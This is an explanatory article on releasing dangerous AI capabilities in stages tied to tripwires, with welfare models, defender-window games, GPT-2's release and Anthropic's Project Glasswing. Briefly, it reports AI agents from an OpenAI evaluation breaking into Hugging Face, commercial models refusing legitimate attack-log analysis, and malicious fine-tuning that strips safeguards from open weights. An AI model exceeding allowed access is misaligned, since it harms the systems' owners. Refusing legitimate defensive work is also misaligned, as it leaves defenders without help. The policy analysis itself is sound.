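# Staged release of dangerous AI capabilities conditioned on tripwires

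## What a tripwire-conditioned release is

Most large AI models go on general release, which means that any paying or registered user can reach them over the internet, or that anyone can download them. Developers have limited some models, or their most dangerous capabilities, to a small group of users, usually because the same skill can be used to help or to harm. A model that finds security holes in software, for example, is as useful to people who break in as to people who repair the holes. In April 2026 TIME reported that leading companies were increasingly restricting their most capable models, including GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, over concerns about cybersecurity and biological research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the article in *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).

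Staged release means making a model available in steps, by user group, model version or permitted use. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for its language model GPT-2. It published the parameters (the numbers learned in training) of four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, and looked for problems between releases. The blog post *Staged release* traces the term from there to its present, vaguer use. For models that stay on the company's own servers, it can mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting few users at first, or leaving out functions such as fine-tuning (further training by the customer).

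A developer can stage a release in any of these ways without saying when the next step will come. In a tripwire-conditioned release, the developer names an event or measurement in advance and promises that when it occurs, a different set of people may use the capability. That event or measurement is called the tripwire, or trigger. The developer or state withholding the capability is called the holder.

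### Laboratory A and the parts of its promise

Suppose an invented developer, Laboratory A, has measured how well its newest model can break into computer networks. It used a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets testers compare models. The task is a simulated 32-step network attack, which the model attempts on a cyber range, a closed-off replica of real computer systems where an attack can't harm anyone outside. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that a proper range needs strict isolation from the public internet and controls on the tools the attacking model may use. The model completes all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs.

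Laboratory A gives the unrestricted version only to vetted defenders, and promises to continue this restriction until another developer's publicly available model succeeds in at least 3 of 10 runs. That model might be a paid service, which its developer can later shut down. It might instead have open weights, meaning that its developer has published the parameters for anyone to download and run. In that case, the developer cannot take back the copies people have made.

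Anyone who promises a tripwire-conditioned release has to settle the capability, who holds it, the trigger, who decides whether the trigger has fired, what access follows, and what happens if the trigger never fires.

The capability held back is often only part of what a model can do. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* explains that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put two products on one underlying model. It designed Fable 5 for wide public use and lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5, which corresponds to Laboratory A's unrestricted version. Holding a capability back also restricts only outsiders, since the developer can still use it. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a company whose staff use a model that also does AI research autonomously, while the public has no access to it.

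Vetted access means that the holder has checked the identity and purpose of every person or organisation it admits. Anthropic (2026), in plans first set out in October 2024, lists two criteria for partners who need adjusted safeguards: their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their intended use is. Vetted defenders' head start is the time they have with the capability before likely attackers get it.

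Laboratory A has not yet named anyone to decide whether a rival succeeded in 3 runs out of 10. If it decides alone, it will be judging a condition that, once met, lets it sell the unrestricted version to everyone. Governments have sometimes taken on part of this role. Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Whoever decides can make a false trigger, in which the tripwire fires although its condition is not met, or a missed trigger, in which the condition is met but the tripwire does not fire.

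On the simplest reading of the promise, the holder makes the unrestricted version generally available once the tripwire is triggered. But a holder could promise something smaller, such as access for any registered security firm, or something larger, such as publishing the weights. A rival's paid service would be a weak reason to publish the weights, since the rival can still close its service or block a customer.

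The trigger may also never fire, either because no rival reaches 3 in 10 or because one does and nobody tests it on the range. Without a review or expiry date, Laboratory A's temporary restriction then becomes permanent, and people who would have used the capability well go without it. OpenAI raised this objection in June 2026, when it limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI was concerned such a process would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, cybersecurity professionals and international partners, and that it said this degree of government oversight should not become a permanent standard.

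### Tripwires that tighten and tripwires that loosen

Holden Karnofsky uses the word tripwire for a trigger that works in the opposite direction. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on early proposals for if-then commitments, and in 2024 he wrote a primer on them for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He describes an if-then commitment as a promise that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. He calls capability X the tripwire capability.

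His worked example is a model that could talk an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He sets the limit at, for instance, enough help to give that person a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Releasing the weights openly would by default break such a commitment, because anyone who has them can remove the model's trained refusals.

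In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six capabilities as candidate tripwires. For each, he wanted a plausible account of how it could cause harm, protections difficult enough to need long preparation, and very high stakes, meaning a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also wanted capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and could be described precisely enough to guide the design of tests. Two of the six concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns cheap mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. The other two concern cyber attacks: raising a moderately resourced state's operations to the level of the top intelligence services, and dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws.

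Karnofsky was less sure of the cyber pair than of the others. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker there, and noted that such a model might be at least as useful for finding and patching flaws as for attacking, though perhaps not in the short run. He suggested intensively studying a model's contribution to offence and defence before deploying it widely. Laboratory A's arrangement suits this uncertainty fairly well, since it gives defenders the capability while the question is open.

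Under an if-then commitment, the developer tests its own model and releases it normally unless a trigger fires, which brings new protections or a delay. Laboratory A starts with restricted access, tests other people's models, and gives more users access when a trigger fires. Karnofsky is more concerned about a missed trigger, which leaves a dangerous model without protection, so he recommends a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near. For Laboratory A, a false trigger is worse because it gives attackers something they did not have, so a cautious version of its rule would fire late.

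Tripwire-conditioned release also calls for different tests from an if-then commitment. Karnofsky observes that developers mostly run easy tests, such as biology quizzes, because a model that fails them is very unlikely to manage the real task. For models that pass, he proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run, and argues that a model that does well on those should be presumed dangerous. An easy test can therefore give reassurance under an if-then commitment, but it can never justify loosening restrictions. A rival model that answers questions about hacking has not shown that it can string 32 steps together, so Laboratory A needs to see it complete the whole attack on the range.

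One policy can contain both directions. Karnofsky allowed for an "escape clause" that let a developer stop adhering to its commitments if someone who was not adhering came close to building more capable models. Under METR's suggested wording, using the clause would be exceptional. The developer would first exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

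The safety frameworks that AI companies publish have mostly grown from the if-then idea. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies issued or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's framework was almost purely if-then at first. In the September 2023 version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, has triggers of both kinds.

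Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) tightens safeguards according to a table that pairs capability thresholds with protections. For example, if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes to maintain filters on the model's inputs and outputs, controls on who may bypass those filters, and security for the weights. The condition for loosening is in an appendix on competitors, which covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That obligation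 lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

So the delay can end because the protections are good enough or because the lead is gone. Anthropic's clause only partly resembles Laboratory A's policy. It holds back development as well as release, and it doesn't provide for access by a vetted group in the meantime. Its trigger is the company's own belief, whereas Laboratory A's is a number that an outsider could check. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. It also remains free to pause when no clause requires it to.

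### Kinds of trigger

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) and similar work treat the timing of a release as a separate question. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, existing safety frameworks settle whether a developer deploys or withholds a model, but not when it should release one. Holders of a dangerous capability can tie its release to five kinds of event, and one promise to release may combine several.

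A rival trigger fires when a competitor has, or is about to have, a comparable capability. Stricter ones, such as Laboratory A's 3-in-10 rule, wait until the rival model is in public use. The usual justification for a rival trigger is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people can already do with other available tools.

A safeguard trigger fires when protections against misuse or loss of control meet a stated standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its Astra model and would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Every if-then commitment implies a safeguard trigger, because the block caused by a dangerous capability lifts once the protections are ready. The model's holder can work towards this trigger,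 whereas it can only wait for one that depends on a rival.

Laboratory A could instead wait until defenders are prepared, for instance until the makers of the main operating systems have patched the flaws that its model found. This condition serves the purpose of the delay most directly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model of open-weight release, finds that a defender-first period gives a head start only if the chosen recipients use the capability before adversaries acquire substitutes, and that the period's wider value depends partly on how many defenders it covers. However, preparedness is hard to observe because it is spread over many organisations, and few of them publish which flaws they have left unpatched.

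A fixed waiting period requires no measurement. The US order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework in which the government may have up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A date-based trigger is certain to fire, whatever testers find in the meantime. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, it scheduled the release of the full weights for 27 July at the latest. British and American government testers published their joint assessment of the model's cyber capability on 23 July, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which left at most four days to act on it.

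Lastly, access may widen when an authority approves it. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control order suspending foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users. Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, but the company was still waiting for permission to release Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. An approval is easy to recognise, but outsiders may not learn what the authority was waiting for, or why it admitted one customer and not another. At the time, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

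## The case for releasing once a rival has the capability

The marginal-risk argument for a rival trigger is that withholding a model prevents less harm as substitutes appear. At some point, the benefits of release to people who would use the model well may outweigh the harm that withholding still prevents.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose that, if no comparable tool existed, general release of Laboratory A's unrestricted model would enable 100 units of damage a month. If a rival's model already lets attackers do 80 of those units, withholding prevents the other 20, which is the marginal risk of release. Meanwhile security teams outside the vetted group, and ordinary customers, go without the model, which might cost them 30 units a month. The monthly value of withholding, V, is then

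V = H(1 − s) − B

where H is the harm that release would enable without substitutes, s is the share of that harm attackers can do anyway, and B is the benefit that everyone else loses. With H at 100 and B at 30, withholding is worth 70 units a month when attackers have no substitute, 20 when a substitute covers half the harm, and nothing when it covers 70 percent. At 80 percent, the restriction costs 10 units a month more than it saves. The break-even share is 1 − B/H, and Laboratory A's 3-in-10 rule is in effect a guess about when attackers will reach it.

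This version leaves out a point in favour of withholding. A rival's public model also serves defenders and ordinary customers, so their loss shrinks too. If they can get a share u of the benefit elsewhere, the formula becomes

V = H(1 − s) − B(1 − u)

When attackers and everyone else can use the rival's model equally well, s equals u and V is (1 − s)(H − B). As long as H is larger than B, V falls towards zero as s rises but never goes below it. With s and u both at 80 percent, withholding is still worth 14 units a month. In this example, withholding does net harm only if attackers have better access to substitutes than everyone else does. With s at 80 percent and u at 20 percent, for instance, V is −4.

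Attackers may well have easier access to powerful models than defenders do. A state agency or criminal group can steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries, or distil a hosted model, which means training a copy on its answers. A hospital's security team is unlikely to do any of these. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Daniel Commey recounts the incident in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* and cautions that nobody has made a controlled comparison of the two kinds of model for such work.

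### Who gets a substitute first

Commey builds a mathematical model in which a laboratory already has a dual-use AI model and a social planner chooses among four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated adversaries can pursue substitutes even while the laboratory restricts its model, and opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many separate organisations and software maintainers.

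While the capability is restricted, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that their chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long they have already waited. His baseline rates are λ_S = 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D = 0.70 a year for defenders. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so about 1.05 years for the adversaries and 1.43 for the defenders. The model also includes how much the capability helps each group (q), how many and how varied the participating defenders are (n), the ongoing harm from opportunistic misuse (m), the ongoing benefit to everyone else (b), and a one-time loss because nobody can recall copied weights (I). Welfare is the total over time of benefits minus harms, with later years counting for less, minus I.

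Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more use of the capability than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D). Commey calculates that by time t, release adds q × e^(−λt) to a group's expected capability, where e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute without release. After one year at the baseline rates, if the model is equally useful to both groups (q = 1), release adds 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at 0.2, release would add 0.22 for defenders and 0.82 for adversaries. Opportunistic adversaries have almost no route to a substitute, so release gives them nearly the whole capability in either case.

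The closest thing to a rival trigger in Commey's model is a threshold for λ_S, the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. Commey varies this rate and holds everything else fixed. If controlled access is better when adversaries never find a substitute, and broad release is better when they find one immediately, the two policies are equally good at exactly one rate. But with enough opportunistic misuse, or a large enough irreversible loss, controlled access is better at every rate, so there is no threshold.

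Commey separately considers the case in which a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, so release adds nothing to its capability. Open weights with safeguards are then better than controlled access if the yearly gains to defenders and everyone else exceed the added opportunistic misuse plus the yearly equivalent of the irreversible loss. In Commey's baseline, measured in arbitrary welfare units, the gains to everyone else are 0.26, the added misuse is 0.21 and the irreversible loss is 0.13. Release therefore comes out ahead only if defenders use it to prevent at least 0.08 units of harm a year.

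Commey calculates the probability that the defenders chosen for a defender-first window have protections in place before the window closes or adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline speeds, the probability is 0.70 for a one-year window. It falls to 0.11 if defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months.

Commey then compared all four policies numerically, first at his baseline and then across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

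| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the mechanisms compete and did not estimate them from data. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3 percent when he widened the ranges and fell to 7.7 percent when he narrowed them. The pattern within the results is more useful, with the share falling from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution to 12.9 percent in the fastest. It rose from 2.5 percent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the highest. So, over the ranges Commey chose, the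 best policy depended more on how many casual attackers a release would equip than on how soon serious ones found a substitute, and a rival trigger reflects only whether a substitute exists.

The right release decision can therefore differ between two equally capable models. Suppose Laboratory A and Laboratory B each have a model that completes the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs. Laboratory A's model has a close substitute that runs on a single graphics card. The nearest substitute for Laboratory B's model needs as much hardware as Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. A state agency could use either substitute, but a casual attacker could use only the one that runs on a single card. If Laboratory B's model ran on cheap hardware, publishing it would give casual attackers this capability for the first time, while publishing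 Laboratory A's model would add much less.

Defenders also respond faster in some fields than in others. In a July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic warned that capable models might let people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. B in the first formula would then be very small compared with H. If B were 2 and H were 100, release would make sense only once substitutes covered 98 percent of the harm. A rival's biology model is therefore a much weaker reason to release than a rival's hacking model, because defenders may be able to use access to a hacking model to write patches.

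Substitutes seem to be arriving faster in cyber security. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Commey notes that this evidence covers only a handful of cyber ranges, and that the gap between release dates differs from the time a particular attacker needs to get a substitute and use it.

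### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI had to weigh several of these considerations when it released GPT-2 in 2019. It announced the model on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and said it was withholding the full version over concerns about malicious use. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), its fears included fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released the two middle versions, with 355 million and 774 million parameters, in May and August.

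OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had publicly released a full-size model. Researchers at Brown University then released one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience in language modelling trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version for about $50,000 of cloud computing. The researchers reasoned that many others could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also replicated the model but decided against publishing it after talking with other researchers.

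In November OpenAI published the last version, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* gave several reasons. A Cornell University survey had scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, an increase OpenAI considered small. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated people could replicate such models anyway. Other developers had produced larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a complete test case. OpenAI was therefore following a schedule that bad news could have interrupted. Rivals' progress made further delay less useful, but OpenAI had not named it in advance as the condition for release.

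People disagreed about whether GPT-2's nine-month staged release had achieved anything. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought it was not particularly useful because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body that included OpenAI, called it "a useful experiment". OpenAI's failure to find misuse doesn't settle the question because, as Solaiman and colleagues concede, skilled groups such as state agencies are hard to observe.

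Anthropic held back its first Claude to avoid a different harm, speeding up progress in AI capabilities. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It said it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it did not publish its methods. It had now begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller.

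In this case H is the extra speed that a demonstration gives to competitors, and a new demonstration adds less speed once others have made a similar one. Competitors also learn little from a product that merely matches those on sale, though it can still help a criminal who had no access before. The argument for releasing after a rival is therefore stronger for this harm than for misuse. But Anthropic described the gap as "smaller", not closed, and did not say how small it had to be. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter took the wording to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead, and worried that deploying it would accelerate a race.

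### OpenAI's comparison with existing open models

By August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it had a more demanding method of measuring marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model with web browsing on tasks related to creating threats. For cyber security, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a prepared system to find hidden text. An attacker with the weights could train the model the same way, so the result is a better guide to the risk of release than a test of the model as published.

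Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered gpt-oss models with other developers' open-weight models and with OpenAI's own closed models. The altered models performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of biological and cyber capability in its safety framework. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might increase biological capability marginally but did not substantially advance the frontier. They write that these findings contributed to the decision to release.

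The comparison with open-weight models estimates what the release adds to what anyone can already download, while the comparison with o3 checks whether the model is dangerous by OpenAI's own standard, whatever other developers have published. A developer that made only the first comparison could justify releasing a very dangerous model by pointing out that an equally dangerous one was already public.

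### Objections and replies

Small increases in risk can accumulate. If each new release raises the harm possible with public tools by 5 percent and every developer judges only its own 5 percent, the total rises by 63 percent after ten releases, though no developer thinks it has released anything dangerous. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first establish a stable threshold of tolerable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers have no shared baseline and that some measure themselves against competitors' models, so total risk could rise undetected. A second release also makes a capability harder to withdraw, because a company or its government can shut down a sole service, but closing one of two achieves little.

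The best reply is that the total risk from many releases does not make one developer's restraint more effective. If nine rivals have released the capability, their releases stay available even if a tenth developer holds back. The total risk is a reason to limit all ten developers, or to spend more on defences, which the *International AI Safety Report* notes can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. This reply is convincing when substitutes are common, but weaker when only two or three developers have the capability, because each then controls much of the supply.

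Each release can also be used to justify the next. Laboratory A has promised to release a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 runs once a rival's succeeds in 3. The rival could then cite Laboratory A's 6 when it releases a model that succeeds in 9. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against earlier ones a slippery slope. GPT-2's credibility scores are a small-scale example of how the choice of baseline matters. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the version OpenAI had released in August, but 0.84 higher than the May version. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023 without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' policies are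 inconsistent about which they use.

A holder can avoid raising the level of public capability by releasing nothing more capable than its rival's model. Laboratory A could release a weaker version that manages 3 in 10, or wait until a rival's model manages 6 in 10. But developers will make errors when they test each other's models, and if they tend to overrate their rivals, public capability will still creep upwards. A fixed ceiling, measured against the world before these models existed, would stop the creep. However, a holder that keeps to its ceiling after rivals have passed it gives up the benefits of release while preventing little harm.

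A comparable rival model may also be harder to misuse. The rival might sell it only as a monitored, strictly filtered service at a price few attackers would pay, even though testers using an unfiltered version report a high score. The holder can respond by matching the form of the rival's release as well as its capability, for example by offering an equally filtered service. Commey proposes that, before a release, a reviewer should name each affected group, list the ways it could get a substitute, estimate what the release would add over a stated period, and say what protections defenders could deploy and when. Such a review would answer the objection, but outsiders would find its estimates harder to check than a score of 3 in 10.

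Open weights are also a problem because they have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Even a plan to publish weights later carries some of this risk. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

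If the rival has published weights of equal capability, nobody can withdraw those either, so the holder's release adds far less that cannot be undone. Worst-case testing of the kind OpenAI used can reveal some of what attackers would do with the weights, but it covers only methods testers know at the time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related point that a baseline comparison on release day does not settle how much harm can follow, since later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections. If such a problem were discovered, the holder of a hosted model could restrict access again, while the publisher of open weights could only warn people.

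## What the delay gives defenders

Keeping a model from attackers helps only if defenders use the time to make attacks harder, and in software security that work is slow. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test that the patch breaks nothing else, ship it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and three colleagues, treats this as a race and calculates how long a laboratory should let defenders use a new AI model before attackers can.

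### How long the window should be

The laboratory moves first by committing to a window of W weeks during which only defenders have the new model. The defender and the attacker then choose their best responses, which makes this a Stackelberg game. A window of zero means immediate public release. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game.

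A better model raises the probability, κ, that a step such as writing a patch succeeds in a given week. Call the probabilities with the previous model κ_prev and those with the new one κ_new. In week t of a release with window W, the two sides work with

κ_Def(t) = κ_new

κ_Adv(t) = κ_prev if t < W, and κ_new from then on

Defenders have a head start only during the window, and it equals the difference between their κ_new and the attackers' κ_prev. Immediate release gives both sides κ_new and an embargo leaves both with κ_prev, so neither creates a head start.

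A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. *The Oracle's Gambit* estimates that each week, an attacker using Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 22 percent chance of finding a given flaw and a 14 percent chance of turning a known flaw into an exploit. The attacker's average time is about 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks. With Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic announced in April, the chances are 31 and 26 percent, and the average falls to 7.1 weeks. A defender's time is calculated the same way for finding the flaw, writing the patch and testing it, plus one week to ship.

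| Who has which model | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

Giving Mythos Preview to everyone makes defenders three weeks faster and attackers 4.6 weeks faster, so defenders fall further behind. Giving it only to defenders puts them a week and a half ahead of attackers.

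A week and a half is still a thin margin, because a patch protects only the people who install it. In the game, 11 percent of users install it each week, so everyone has it after nine weeks, which matches the average of about 63 days that software companies take to fix a known flaw. The damage an exploit does each week is proportional to the share of users still unprotected. In the last row of the table, about 83 percent of users would still be exposed when the attacker was ready.

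The full game adds a second flaw and a second route for the attacker, who can compare the patched software with the old version to locate the flaw. Defenders' losses are in units of one week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw. When both sides had the same model, upgrading both from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview lowered losses only from 13.79 to 13.22 and raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers stayed on Opus 4.6, losses fell to 9.47 and the frequency to 0.26.

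The laboratory's payoff subtracts the cost of waiting from the defenders' welfare:

U(W) = u_Def(W) − c × W

Here u_Def is the defenders' welfare, which is negative because it consists of losses, and c is the laboratory's loss from each week of withholding. With c at 0.05, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, it spared defenders 3.48 units of loss, while the laboratory lost 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. Keeping attackers on the old model for all 48 weeks would have spared defenders 3.75, only 0.27 more, and the laboratory would have lost another 1.2.

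The 24-week window is not a recommendation. The best window shrinks as c rises, and nobody outside a laboratory knows c. It is also only 12 weeks when the game has one flaw instead of two. The probabilities came from five simulated experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which read benchmark results and estimated weekly success rates. The finding that some window is better than none is more robust. When Landolt and his colleagues drew the probabilities at random from the experts' range of uncertainty, a defender-only window was best in 80 to 95 percent of draws, depending on the model being released.

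The game also omits competition between laboratories, which is left for later research, so attackers keep the old model until the laboratory gives them access to the new one. If a rival publishes a comparable model in week R, defenders' window is the smaller of W and R. At the rates above, a rival model published before about week 10 would come out before the average defender has shipped a patch.

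### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the closest thing so far to a real trial of a defender-only window. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company would not make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners that would use the model for defence, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

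The partners could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

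Anthropic said it eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, but first needed safeguards that would detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these on a less capable Opus model. The announcement gave no date and no score that the safeguards had to reach, so the company would decide for itself when they were good enough. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic gave rivals' progress as a reason to hurry, saying it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warning that they might release them without safeguards.

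The partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published how many of the flaws found there got through each stage.

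| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Model reports a flaw and rates it high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic check it | 1,752 |
| Check confirms a real flaw | 1,587 |
| Check confirms high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patch it | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive before they had been checked. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to 281 projects, of which 97, about 6 percent, are confirmed patched.

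Anthropic said the number was low partly because most reports were only a few weeks old and partly because some maintainers patch without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that the model was adding work for maintainers who were already overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly. Meanwhile, companies using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a new Anthropic scanning product. These companies were fixing their own code, so they didn't need to wait for volunteers.

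These figures agree with one result from *The Oracle's Gambit*, that the probabilities for writing and testing patches affected attacks and defenders' losses more than the other three probabilities in the game. During the Glasswing weeks, defenders could find flaws much faster than they could fix them, and a longer window would have helped mainly by giving maintainers time to catch up. Having more maintainers would also have helped clear the backlog.

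On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It said it had not yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for general release, and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use. The release came less than three months after the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

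Anthropic's general release in June didn't end the defenders' head start in hacking. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the public model, Fable 5, would not respond to certain queries about cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic passed those to the weaker Opus 4.8. The vetted partners received the less restricted Mythos 5, so they kept the hacking ability while the public got the model's other abilities.

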